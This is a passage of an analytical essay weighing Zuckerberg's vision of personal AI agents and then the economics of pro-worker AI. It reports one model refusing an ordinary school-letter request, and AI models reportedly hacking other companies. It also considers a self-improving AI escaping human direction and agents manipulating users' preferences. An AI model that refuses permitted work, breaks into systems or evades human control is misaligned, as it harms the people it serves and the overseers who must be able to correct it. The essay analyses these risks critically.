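Zuckerberg supports his claim about prosperity with famous inventors who started outside established institutions. The Wright brothers are a good example. They paid for their aircraft with profits from their bicycle shop, while Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 from the US War Department, built one that crashed into the Potomac. Michael Faraday, a former bookbinder's apprentice, is a weaker example because he worked out how to generate electricity in 1831, after eighteen years at the Royal Institution, which had given him a salary and a laboratory. Zuckerberg claims only that major advances rarely come from established institutions alone, which is compatible with Faraday's career, but a personal agent wouldn't have given Faraday a laboratory.

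Zuckerberg prefers invention to automation because its benefits have no obvious limit. A person can ask only so many questions in a day, while a superintelligence could keep inventing things that help her. He also thinks this emphasis will be better for employment. But companies usually invent and automate at the same time. A strawberry-picking robot, for example, is an invention that automates picking. The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, makes the same point in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*.

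It is also unclear who would do the inventing. If a woman asks her agent to find a drug for her father's disease and it finds one, she has made an important decision but hasn't discovered anything. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future*, an analyst's critique, gives people a larger role, because someone still has to judge what the agent produces. A trained chemist could judge the new drug, but most of the billions of people Meta hopes to reach could not, unless their agents also taught them enough chemistry.

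### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg defends his claim about safety with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong. He thinks that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

A simple model shows what this would take. Let each side's strength be the merits of its case, m, multiplied by the skill of its lawyer, s, and let its chance of winning be its share of the total:

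P = m₁s₁ / (m₁s₁ + m₂s₂)

Suppose your case is twice as good as your opponent's. With equally skilled lawyers, you win two times in three. If your opponent's lawyer is ten times as skilled as yours, you win only one time in six. Now suppose AI makes both lawyers a hundred times better. Your chance is still one in six, because the improvements cancel out. Giving everyone better lawyers makes the courts fairer only if it also closes the gap in skill between them.

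Free AI agents might close the gap between richer and poorer parties in simple legal cases. A dispute over a rental deposit involves a limited number of relevant facts and good arguments, so a free agent may find them all, and a more expensive one couldn't do much better. This would be a big improvement for the many people who now have no lawyer in such disputes. In a commercial case with ten million documents, the side that can afford a more thorough search would keep its advantage.

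Some advantages have little to do with skill. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that an insurer, which goes to court repeatedly, can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight those likely to set a helpful precedent, while an injured driver has one case and wants to win it. Giving both sides brilliant lawyers wouldn't remove the insurer's advantage, although AI agents could help thousands of drivers act together. Serious Insights also expects machine-written claims and motions to flood the courts, which would help whoever could pay to check them. The courts could use AI to keep up, but they would need money for it too.

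How far the gap closes depends on how Meta allocates computing power. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more, which he says will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But people's bids depend on how much money they have as well as how much they want something. A tenant facing eviction might offer her last $50 and lose to a landlord who can easily spare $500. Serious Insights gives the example of a company that outbids a rare-disease researcher to train an advertising system. For many purposes the free version would be enough. A good maths tutor helps a child even if a richer child has a better one, but the outcome of a lawsuit depends on how each side's agent compares with the other's.

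Zuckerberg argues elsewhere in the essay that the police and the military can keep criminals in check even when the criminals use the same models, because the police and the military will have more compute and so get more intelligence out of those models. If that is right, a bank with more compute should also be able to beat its customer.

### Attacks, accidents and shared costs

Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for computer security than for law. When a defender finds a flaw in a program, its maker can send the fix to every copy. Zuckerberg thinks superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, and if it does, defenders will have won. Until then, defenders have to protect everything against attackers who need to find only one weakness, and a hospital that can't update its old scanners stays vulnerable.

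Biological weapons are much harder to fit into his account. Suppose three billion people have superintelligent agents and one in ten million of them, or 300 people, tries to start an epidemic. If each attempt has an independent 99% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The numbers are invented, but they show that defenders can be far stronger than attackers and still fail to prevent an epidemic. Deterrence may not help much either. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warns in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that someone could release an engineered virus without anyone being able to tell who made it.

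Zuckerberg replies that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, governments to control dangerous materials, and regulators to approve new treatments faster. The case of Aum Shinrikyo partly supports him. The Japanese cult had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet nobody is known to have died from its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin. Making a biological weapon is clearly harder than reading about one. But Aum failed partly because it lacked skill, and Zuckerberg promises everyone an endlessly patient tutor with a PhD in every subject, which could help a similar group gain that skill.

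Zuckerberg says he would adjust the strategy if AI did start to cause biological harm. Platformer objects that this is no plan for a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, because the first one could kill millions of people. Meta also couldn't withdraw an open model that people had already downloaded. Zuckerberg was more cautious in his Meta letter of July 2025, where he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it made open source.

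Other harms can occur without malice. Suppose a thousand farmers share an underground water supply. Pumping extra water earns one farmer $100 but costs the group $500 in future water, or 50 cents each. His AI agent is right to recommend it, since he comes out $99.50 ahead. But if all thousand farmers follow the same advice, each gains $100 and loses $500. More intelligent agents wouldn't change this, because each agent's advice is already correct for its own user.

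Agents could help by making negotiation easier. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can bargain their way out of such problems when bargaining costs little, and a thousand agents might draft an agreement overnight. But each farmer would do best by breaking the agreement while the other 999 kept it, so someone would have to enforce it. Buterin saw a milder version of the problem when he advised Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which small donations help determine how a larger fund supports public projects. Donors had no way to signal that a project was harmful, so he proposed letting them pay to reduce its funding. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised groups find it much harder to deal with harms than to reward benefits.

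### Whose goals an agent should follow

Zuckerberg complains that most labs treat alignment (making an AI system pursue intended goals or values) as a way to enforce one set of values on everyone. He says a leading model refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. Meta would instead align each agent with its user's goals and values, within legal and safety limits.

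These approaches give different results when a user wants something lawful that is bad for someone else. Suppose a landlord asks for a lawful letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving before she learns she can stay. An agent aligned only with the landlord writes the most frightening letter it can. An agent aligned with values that most people share, such as honesty, might write a firm letter that mentions her rights. Zuckerberg could answer that the tenant's own agent will tell her about them. That works if she asks in time, but young children and people not yet born have no agents.

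The refusal over the school letter looks like overreach, because reasonable people disagree about tests. But someone at Meta still has to decide where the safety limits go. Serious Insights notes that the hard problem of governing AI then moves into product policy and law, so Meta can't avoid acting on some values of its own.

"What the user wants" can mean several things. In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished a person's instructions from their intentions, their actual preferences, the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, and their interests. A man who asks for another hour of videos at two in the morning has given a clear instruction, but at breakfast he may just as clearly wish he had gone to bed.

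People also adapt their wants to what seems possible. Jon Elster called such wants adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), titled after the fable of the fox who decides he never wanted the grapes he can't reach. A girl whose family has told her that engineering is for boys may ask her agent to help her become a secretary, and a loyal agent will help. Zuckerberg argues that people should decide what matters in their own lives, and he is right to distrust a company that would overrule her. Still, the agent could mention engineering and then respect her choice. To do that well, it needs some idea of her interests beyond the goals she states.

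Manipulation is a more serious problem because the agent may cause it. An agent that plans someone's evenings for ten years will affect what he enjoys. Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents that act against their interests. That is plausible when people notice, but someone who has come to want whatever his agent offers will see no reason to complain. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* describes an agent with access to people's health, money and relationships as a potential "data-harvesting and dependency engine", and doubts that the company behind Facebook and Instagram should supply it. The suspicion is fair because the company depends on advertising, but it isn't evidence of how the agents will behave.

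### When AI directs itself

Recursive self-improvement is the hardest problem for Zuckerberg's position. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, a lab will fall behind unless it lets its system direct substantial compute to self-improvement. But such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could then become the single dominant superintelligence he fears while running on a fraction of the world's compute. He considers whether several labs might reach this point at once and their systems might check each other, but he sees no clear reason to expect those systems to be benevolent. So he wants people to direct the significant majority of intelligence. Meta and others would build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals.

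However, people could hold most of the compute and still have a minority of the intelligence. If a self-improving system has a fraction f of all compute and uses it k times as efficiently as everyone else, its share of the total intelligence is fk / (fk + 1 − f). With a tenth of the compute and Zuckerberg's factor of 100, its share is about 92%. For people to keep most of the intelligence, the system would have to run on less than 1% of the compute, which is hard to call a substantial amount.

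Zuckerberg's best response would be to copy the system's improvements into everyone's personal agents, so that k falls back towards one. How well this works depends on how quickly the improvements are copied. If efficiency doubled every month and copying took three months, the system would stay eight times as efficient as the personal agents, and with a tenth of the compute it would have 47% of the intelligence. People would also still need to control the system to make sure that it handed over the improvements it found.

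He writes that an AI engaged in self-improvement is "by definition" advancing its own goals, which concedes more than he needs to. An AI could improve AI systems for purposes that people set, just as an engineer can redesign an engine to a client's specification. Having accepted this definition, he says that letting an AI direct its own goals isn't inherently harmful while the overall balance of power favours people. That fits his belief that competing interests are natural, but it is hard to reconcile with his proposal that people should direct superintelligence. It is also hard to reconcile with his warning that the most dangerous scenario is labs keeping powerful models for themselves, since a self-improving system would probably run inside a lab. He does ask labs to watch such a system's objectives and to coordinate if it behaves harmfully. These precautions are sensible, but they depend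 on people being able to understand and control the system, however well power is balanced.

Zuckerberg thinks mass adoption will settle much of this. He says billions of people won't use agents they don't trust, so if billions do use them, the labs will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But trusting an agent to order groceries tells someone little about what it would do if it could take over a data centre. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report a reply from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and Aguirre asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable. A balance of power between users does little to protect people from an agent that does something none of its users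 asked for.

### Two other plans for dispersing power

In *Our principles*, from April 2026, Altman presents almost the same choice as Zuckerberg, between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding power in a decentralised way. He wants to put general AI in as many hands as possible. But he adds that AI labs shouldn't make the key decisions about AI alone, and that democratic processes should play a part. That could help with problems like the farmers' shared water, although Altman doesn't specify which decisions or processes he means.

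Altman is also more willing than Zuckerberg to limit what individuals can do. He can imagine periods when OpenAI would give up some empowerment to make society more resilient to new risks, and others when it would work with governments to solve a serious safety problem before going further. Zuckerberg allows for delay when American labs have a comfortable lead, but warns that when they don't, holding back their models by even a month could put their lead at risk.

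Zuckerberg favours competition between AI providers more than Altman does. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that Altman does not mention a world with many competing providers. He wants everyone to have access to AGI, but OpenAI could supply it to everyone and still call this decentralisation. Zuckerberg wants several leading labs whose models have different values, along with open models that anyone can run.

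Buterin dislikes concentrated power as much as either of them, but he doesn't think spreading technology is enough. He instead proposes defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack and don't rely on a central authority. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade, which helps it leave a lot of power to its cantons. Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that dispersing power where attack is easy creates a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and taking permanent control.

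Buterin would defend against an engineered virus by investing in air filtering, wastewater monitoring, and vaccines that people could make locally from open-source instructions. These would protect people without anyone having to find the attacker first. Zuckerberg also wants faster cures, but he expects much of the protection to come from giving defenders more compute. Buterin's plan is better suited to cases where an attacker needs to succeed only once. But it depends on telling defensive technologies from offensive ones, and he admits that some could be either.

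Defences also take years to build, and critics in AI safety told Buterin that superintelligence might arrive first. He found this the most compelling objection to his original essay. In response, he proposes legal liability, mainly for users, to encourage AI tools that keep checking what their user wants. Developers and the companies that offer AI as a service could be liable too, since many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

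If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Zuckerberg proposes no comparable measure. In one version of Buterin's proposal, industrial AI hardware would keep running only if three international bodies signed their approval every week. That is a lot of central power for an advocate of decentralisation to accept, and he limits it by making each approval apply to every device, so that the bodies couldn't shut down some users' hardware while letting others continue.

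### Access without ownership

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agrees with Zuckerberg's goal but not his method. According to Shimabukuro (2026), Goertzel objects that users of a system can have equal power relative to one another without sharing control of the system. If Meta runs the agents of two rival shopkeepers, the agents may be evenly matched, but Meta can still change the rules for both.

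Zuckerberg's answer is partly open source. Chan and Ortutay report that on the day of his essay, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer. Anyone who has downloaded it can keep using it whatever Meta decides, while most AI customers have no such guarantee for the models they pay for. But Zuckerberg promises to open only some of Meta's models, and one that fits on a laptop will generally be weaker than one that needs a data centre. People who want the strongest models will have access to them, but they won't own them and will have no say if the company withdraws them.

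Zuckerberg also offers a fully private mode, in which even Meta couldn't see a person's information, though Meta could still change the model or the price. He is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models. The directors are a real check on day-to-day decisions, but Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect them.

Competition would protect users better if they could easily switch providers. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agrees with Zuckerberg about the importance of open-source AI but told the reporters that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems. Serious Insights wants people to be able to take their identity and their agent's memory to another provider. Zuckerberg promises that users' information will be private, but he doesn't promise that they can take it with them. Someone whose agent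 had learned about her health, work and family for ten years would find it hard to give up, even for a better one, if she had to start again from nothing.

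## AI designed to complement human skill

Some economists want AI to make workers' skills more valuable. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that societies choose the direction a technology takes, and that AI should extend what people can do. Zuckerberg's personal agents wouldn't be enough for them, because someone could own a very capable agent and still lose their job to another agent.

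Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn about $79,000 a year in the United States. The first directs every step of a repair through a headset, so an airline could hire people with no training and pay them less. The second suggests tests and fills in paperwork, which helps mechanics take on harder repairs but also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft, work that hardly anyone does yet, so the new mechanics don't displace anyone. The researchers call only this kind of technology, which creates new tasks for people, unambiguously pro-worker.

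They think modern AI suits this purpose because it can help with judgment, while older software could only follow rules. Modern AI also makes mistakes, and they argue that a machine working alone has to be nearly flawless, whereas a tool like a stethoscope can help a doctor without being perfect. This is a good reason to keep surgeons in operating theatres, but in many other jobs an employer might accept a machine that makes more mistakes than a person if it costs much less.

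### From Licklider to the Turing Trap

In 1960 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon work together so closely that they could think as no human brain ever had. He had recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as plotting graphs. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer with a similar aim, wrote a report on augmenting human intellect in 1962 and demonstrated the mouse, linked documents and shared editing in 1968.

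Many AI researchers preferred the goal Alan Turing suggested in 1950, a machine that could pass for a human in conversation. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) warns that if they succeed, workers will be trapped, because they will have lost the bargaining power they would need to improve their position. While a company needs what its workers know, they can demand a share of the proceeds and a say in decisions. Once a machine has the same knowledge, the company can own the machine, copy it and do without the workers. A government could still pay them an income, but they would have little power to object if it stopped. Brynjolfsson compares this to free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners broke the deal.

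He also argues that augmentation creates more wealth than automation. If Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated all the work of his day, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and unlimited clay pots. But they would still have been far poorer and sicker than we are, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods. This is a good argument against machines that only copy existing work, but a much weaker one against AI that makes discoveries, since Daedalus's machines might then have invented vaccines too. The argument about bargaining power still holds for AI that makes discoveries, and may even get stronger, because such AI could replace inventors as well as potters.

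### How tasks determine wages

In economics, automation means that a machine takes over a task a person used to do. Augmentation means that a machine makes a person more productive at a task the person keeps, or makes a new human task possible. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo developed a model that shows why the difference matters. Here is a simple version, in which output Y depends on ten equally important tasks:

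Y = x₁^0.1 × x₂^0.1 × … × x₁₀^0.1

Each x is the amount of one task that workers or machines do. In this economy, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, each task always accounts for 10% of total income, because when a task gets cheaper, people buy proportionately more of it. If workers do six of the ten tasks and machines do four, workers receive 60% of income.

If AI takes over two of the workers' tasks, their share of output falls from 60% to 40%. If the number of workers stays the same, wages rise only if output grows by more than half, because 40% of the new output has to be more than 60% of the old.

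Whether output grows that much depends on how much the machines produce. Suppose there are K machines and L workers, each spread evenly across their tasks, and one machine does as much of a task as one worker. Automating the two tasks then multiplies output by (K/L)^0.2. With twice as many machines as workers, output rises by 15% and wages fall by 23%. With ten times as many, output rises by 58% and wages rise by 6%. Workers therefore lose most from machines that replace them without producing much more, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies.

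The loss might not last. Machines now earn a larger share of income, so their owners have a reason to build more, which raises output and wages. The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning showed in 2019 that under standard assumptions, including competitive markets, average wages eventually rise if machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods. But that could take longer than a displaced worker's career, and in the ten-task economy labour's share stays at 40% however many machines people build.

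If AI had instead augmented workers, doubling what they could do in all six of their original tasks, output and the average wage would each have risen by about 52%, and labour's share would have stayed at 60%. Workers in a particular trade could still lose if the price of their work fell faster than the amount they sold rose. New tasks can also restore some of the share that labour loses to automation. If inventions added two tasks that only people could do, workers would have six tasks out of twelve, and their share would rise from 40% to 50%.

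History suggests that new tasks matter a great deal. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But according to *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021), new tasks roughly balanced automated ones in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, then fell well behind for three. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. And much of the new work after 1980 was in professional and managerial jobs, which didn't help a machinist without a degree.

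### Acemoglu's reply to the Pope

In an op-ed of 28 May 2026, also published in Social Europe, Acemoglu welcomed Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which treats AI's current direction as a threat to human dignity. But he thought the Pope should have challenged the industry's aim of imitating people, since human and machine intelligence are so different. In his analogy, Phil Jackson, who coached the Chicago Bulls in the 1990s, would have been foolish to make Michael Jordan play like Scottie Pippen and Dennis Rodman, because the team won through their complementary skills.

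Acemoglu also rejected the argument that governments can automate first and redistribute later. He wrote that four decades of digital automation have concentrated the gains at the top while productivity growth has disappointed. He expects an automation-first approach to be a disaster in developing countries, where a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty for billions of people.

Acemoglu is right that people and AI models learn in different ways, but different ways of learning can produce the same ability. One translator may have learned Spanish from her grandmother and another from textbooks, and a client may not be able to tell their work apart. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis also counts against his claim that AI has yet to show genuine creativity. He acknowledged such progress in August, before that proof, when he told Fortune (2026) that "it's really great,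 the way proofs are being done".

He has a partial defence, since his op-ed allows that models can learn by trial and error where success is clearly defined, as in formal proofs. In June he told Fortune that current models can't read a room and fail where human judgment is most valuable. Success in mathematics doesn't refute that, but it shows that a difference in kind between people and models doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead in any particular field.

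The basketball analogy also doesn't account for copying. Jackson needed Pippen partly because he had only one Jordan, while a company can run thousands of copies of a good model. To stay useful as partners, people have to not only differ from AI but also add something that another copy of it would not.

### What workers want AI to do

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks that they do on computers. Between January and May 2025, the workers rated how much they would want an AI to do each task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). They first had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job. A separate group of 52 AI experts rated what AI could already do.

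Workers rated their desire for automation above 3 on average for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason they gave for wanting it was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks were rated above 3, and one worker wanted help with repetitive steps but "no content creation". When the researchers matched companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks, 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers had little desire to automate.

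Shao and colleagues also report that an "equal partnership" with AI was the most common preference in 45.2% of occupations, and that workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. These results are less convincing because the researchers asked how much collaboration a task would *need* for the worker and the AI to complete it effectively, which is a question about facts, not about preferences. "Equal partnership" is their name for the middle answer, "moderate collaboration needed", which a worker could choose while wanting the AI to do everything or nothing.

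The automation ratings are better evidence, and they complicate the case for complementing workers. Many people want a machine to take over parts of their job. This makes sense for each worker, since a nurse who spends less time on forms has more time for patients. But if every nurse saves the same hours, the hospital may employ fewer nurses. The survey covered only existing tasks, so it provides no evidence about the new tasks that Acemoglu and colleagues value most.

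### When people and AI work together

If people and AI complement each other, a team should be able to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Researchers call this synergy. It is harder to achieve than augmentation, where the team only has to beat the person. The largest review so far, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find experiments involving generative AI and combine their results. By 26 October it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers.

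People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. In 2024 the same researchers had found a similar pattern across 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

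*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports that in one of those older cases, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. The combination can beat both when people alone are more accurate than the AI. In a test of identifying birds from photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways a team can go wrong. People may accept bad advice because it looks authoritative, reject good advice they don't understand, or stop paying attention after the AI has been right many times.

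These results count against the assumption that adding a person improves an AI's work, and they give companies a reason to remove the person wherever the AI does better alone. But they don't rule out useful collaboration. The test is slightly unfair to teams because it compares them with whichever of the person or the AI did better in each experiment, and the better score is partly luck. Teams also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is how Acemoglu and colleagues want them to work. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and that their AI agents may have misread some papers.

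Training may help too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 of the earlier studies and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Teams tended to achieve synergy when participants got this feedback along with the AI's explanations, but tended to do worse than the better partner alone when participants got only explanations. This is plausible because people can't learn when to trust an adviser if they never find out when it was wrong.

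Acemoglu and colleagues give an example of complementary skills from China, where food couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings. Couriers with hearing impairments got worse reviews than others until 2024, when a delivery platform added a tool that turned their text into speech and customers' speech into text. The gap in reviews then closed. The AI did the part of the job these couriers found hardest, and they were already good at the rest.

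### One worker's automation and another's opportunity

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) object in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's task can augment another person's work. If AI learned to diagnose common illnesses as well as a doctor, it would automate part of the doctor's job, but nurses could then treat patients they now have to refer. So a lab that builds AI to imitate doctors might help many more workers than it harms. By contrast, a tool that augments people with rare skills can increase inequality.

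Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this. They use the term "expertise-leveling" for technologies that let less expert workers do what experts did, and say the effects on workers are mixed. For instance, with ride-hailing apps, drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets. Far more Americans became drivers, but drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

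Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, thinks this exposes a contradiction in their definition. Expertise earns high pay partly because it is scarce, so a technology that gives more people expertise also makes it less valuable. Universal education took away the advantage of the few people who could already read, but nobody calls it anti-worker.

Gans is right that "makes expertise more valuable" is a poor test of what is good for workers as a whole. Acemoglu and colleagues don't follow it strictly, since they want looser licensing rules so that nurses with AI tools can do more of doctors' work. The task model offers a better test, which is whether the income from a task still goes to a worker. It does if a nurse takes over a doctor's task, but if a machine takes over, the income goes to the machine's owner. The doctor loses the task either way, but this difference explains why automating diagnosis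 could be good for workers if the patients go to nurses, and bad for them if the patients go to a chatbot.

### Whether anyone can steer the technology

AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) objects that millions of business decisions determine how a technology affects jobs, and no federal plan can control them. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a company that keeps its staff while rivals automate may lose customers, and a country that discourages automation may lose exporters.

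Governments have changed the direction of technology before, though. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson point to renewable energy, where subsidies and regulation helped make solar power cheap. But whereas officials can measure a power station's carbon emissions, they have no comparable measure of whether software is pro-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues describe an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work, and suspect that it differs little as technology from the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The difference lies in what the employer wants, so an official who inspected the two programs might not be able to tell which to subsidise.

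Gans asks for a clearer account of what the market gets wrong, as economists can give for pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues offer one. When workers earn more than they could elsewhere, managers can profit by making them easier to replace, even if the new machines reduce total output. Brynjolfsson adds that job losses harm families and communities that have no part in the employer's decision. These are real market failures, but they apply only to some automation, so a policy that discouraged all automation would also hold back machines that make most people better off.

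The most direct remedy is to tax hiring and training at the same rate as equipment and software, as Acemoglu and colleagues propose. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and employers also paid payroll tax on staff but not on software. Equal rates would remove a subsidy for automation without requiring anyone to decide which tools are good for workers. The effect might be modest, since Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that optimal taxes would raise American employment by about 4% but labour's share of income by less than one percentage point.

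Procurement could do more in health care and education, which together make up almost a quarter of the American economy. Public insurance pays 43% of the country's health spending, so the government could, for example, pay for care by nurses who use AI tools. Foreign competition is also weaker in these sectors, because patients and pupils mostly need someone nearby. A 2009 law set a precedent by using payments and penalties to get hospitals to adopt electronic records. About 10% of hospitals had them before the law, and nearly all did within a decade. But many doctors now complain about the hours they spend typing into those records, so a government can spread a technology without making work better.

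Antitrust action could help start-ups whose tools don't suit the dominant AI companies. Acemoglu and colleagues say many start-ups now build what those companies will buy. But more competition might also push employers to cut costs faster, so antitrust action would work better alongside the tax change than alone.

Acemoglu and colleagues also want workers to have rights over their expertise, since a company can now record its best employees and use the recordings to train AI to replace them. A single worker couldn't bargain for much, because the company could record someone else, so unions would probably have to negotiate for everyone. Such rights would also make helpful tools more expensive. One example of pro-worker AI that Acemoglu and colleagues give, Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians, relies on cases that experienced electricians documented.

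### If AI no longer needs a partner

The hardest objection to answer is that complementarity may be temporary. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, strong players working with computers could still beat the best computers playing alone. Today a human partner adds little or nothing to the best chess programs. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models a similar process for the whole economy. In the model, each worker can do tasks up to some level of complexity, and the level that machines can reach keeps rising. Workers above the machines' level may benefit from automation, but once machines pass a worker's own level, the skills she has built up lose all their value.

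Licklider conceded in 1960 that machines might one day surpass the human brain at most of what it does, but he expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances together for a long time before then. He thought this period might last anywhere from 10 to 500 years.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that AGI is probably distant, and that it would be foolish to stop investing in human skills on the assumption that it is close. Even someone who expects it much sooner could agree that a decade of better jobs is worth having. But how long AI will complement human skill affects which investments make sense. A tool that helps today's nurses can pay for itself in a year, while a student who starts medical school now may need more than ten years to become a specialist. Whether people could still earn a living if AI surpassed them at every task is a separate question, since their work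 wouldn't necessarily become worthless.

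## Whether paid work would remain

People might keep their jobs even if AI could do every task better than they can. The usual argument relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less to do that task than another producer would, even if the other producer is better at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) borrows a textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary. The investor hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

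The investor has limited hours, and Smith argues that AI is similarly limited by compute. However much compute the world builds, its owners will have to choose how to use it. They will choose the most valuable uses and leave other work to people, who don't need compute. Zuckerberg makes the same argument in Meta's August 2026 essay. He writes that if people can use AI to invent very valuable things, it will make more sense to use compute for that than for automating existing jobs.

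### What a person could charge

Suppose an hour of compute can produce either $1,000 worth of drug design or ten ledgers for small businesses. Each AI ledger then costs the owner of the compute $100 in forgone drug design. A bookkeeper who makes one ledger an hour can charge up to $100 for it, even though the AI is ten times as fast.

Now suppose companies build so much compute that the best drug projects have all they can use, and an extra hour of it earns only $10. Having AI do a ledger then costs $1, so the bookkeeper can't charge more than that. She still has a comparative advantage in ledgers and someone may still hire her, but she can't live on $1 an hour unless the prices of the things she buys have fallen about as much as her pay.

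In general, if an extra hour of compute is worth v and produces n ledgers, a person who makes h ledgers an hour can earn at most

w = v × h / n

So better software can lower wages, just as more compute can. If n rose from 10 to 1,000, the bookkeeper's ceiling would be $1 even if drug design were still worth $1,000 an hour. Software has improved that much before. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

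Smith denies that any amount of compute could make comparative advantage irrelevant, because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. But the ceiling on the bookkeeper's pay depends on the least valuable use that still gets compute. A rich society might pay a great deal for the first cure for Alzheimer's disease but very little for the thousandth slightly better headache pill.

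Smith's own example shows how a job could disappear. He imagines that an AI doctor provides $1,000 of value in an appointment and a human doctor provides $200, while the compute used for the AI's appointment could instead produce $2,000 of electrical engineering. The AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. But if the engineering were worth only $700, a patient could pay that much for the AI doctor and still gain $300, while a free appointment with the human would be worth only $200, so the human doctor would have no patients at any price. Five appointments with her wouldn't replace one with the AI, because the patient wants a single good diagnosis.

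*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects that the theory of comparative advantage depends on simplifying assumptions that break down when AI is strong enough. In its simplest form, for example, the theory ignores the time and effort it takes to deal with a trading partner. If a shopkeeper has to spend $2 worth of time explaining her accounts to the bookkeeper and checking the result, she won't replace a $1 ledger with the bookkeeper, even if the bookkeeper works for free.

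Meta's promise of free agents for billions of people creates a further problem for Zuckerberg. If the shopkeeper's free agent can do her accounts, she has no reason to pay anyone $100 to do them. As Meta makes AI cheaper, people can earn less from work that AI can do.

### Horses, land and energy

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed when motor vehicles arrived. Smith explains that horses needed city land for stables and people's time for their care, and both became more valuable in other uses. People and AI both need energy and land. If there were no limit on how much energy AI's owners could turn into compute, they might bid up the price of energy until many people couldn't afford food.

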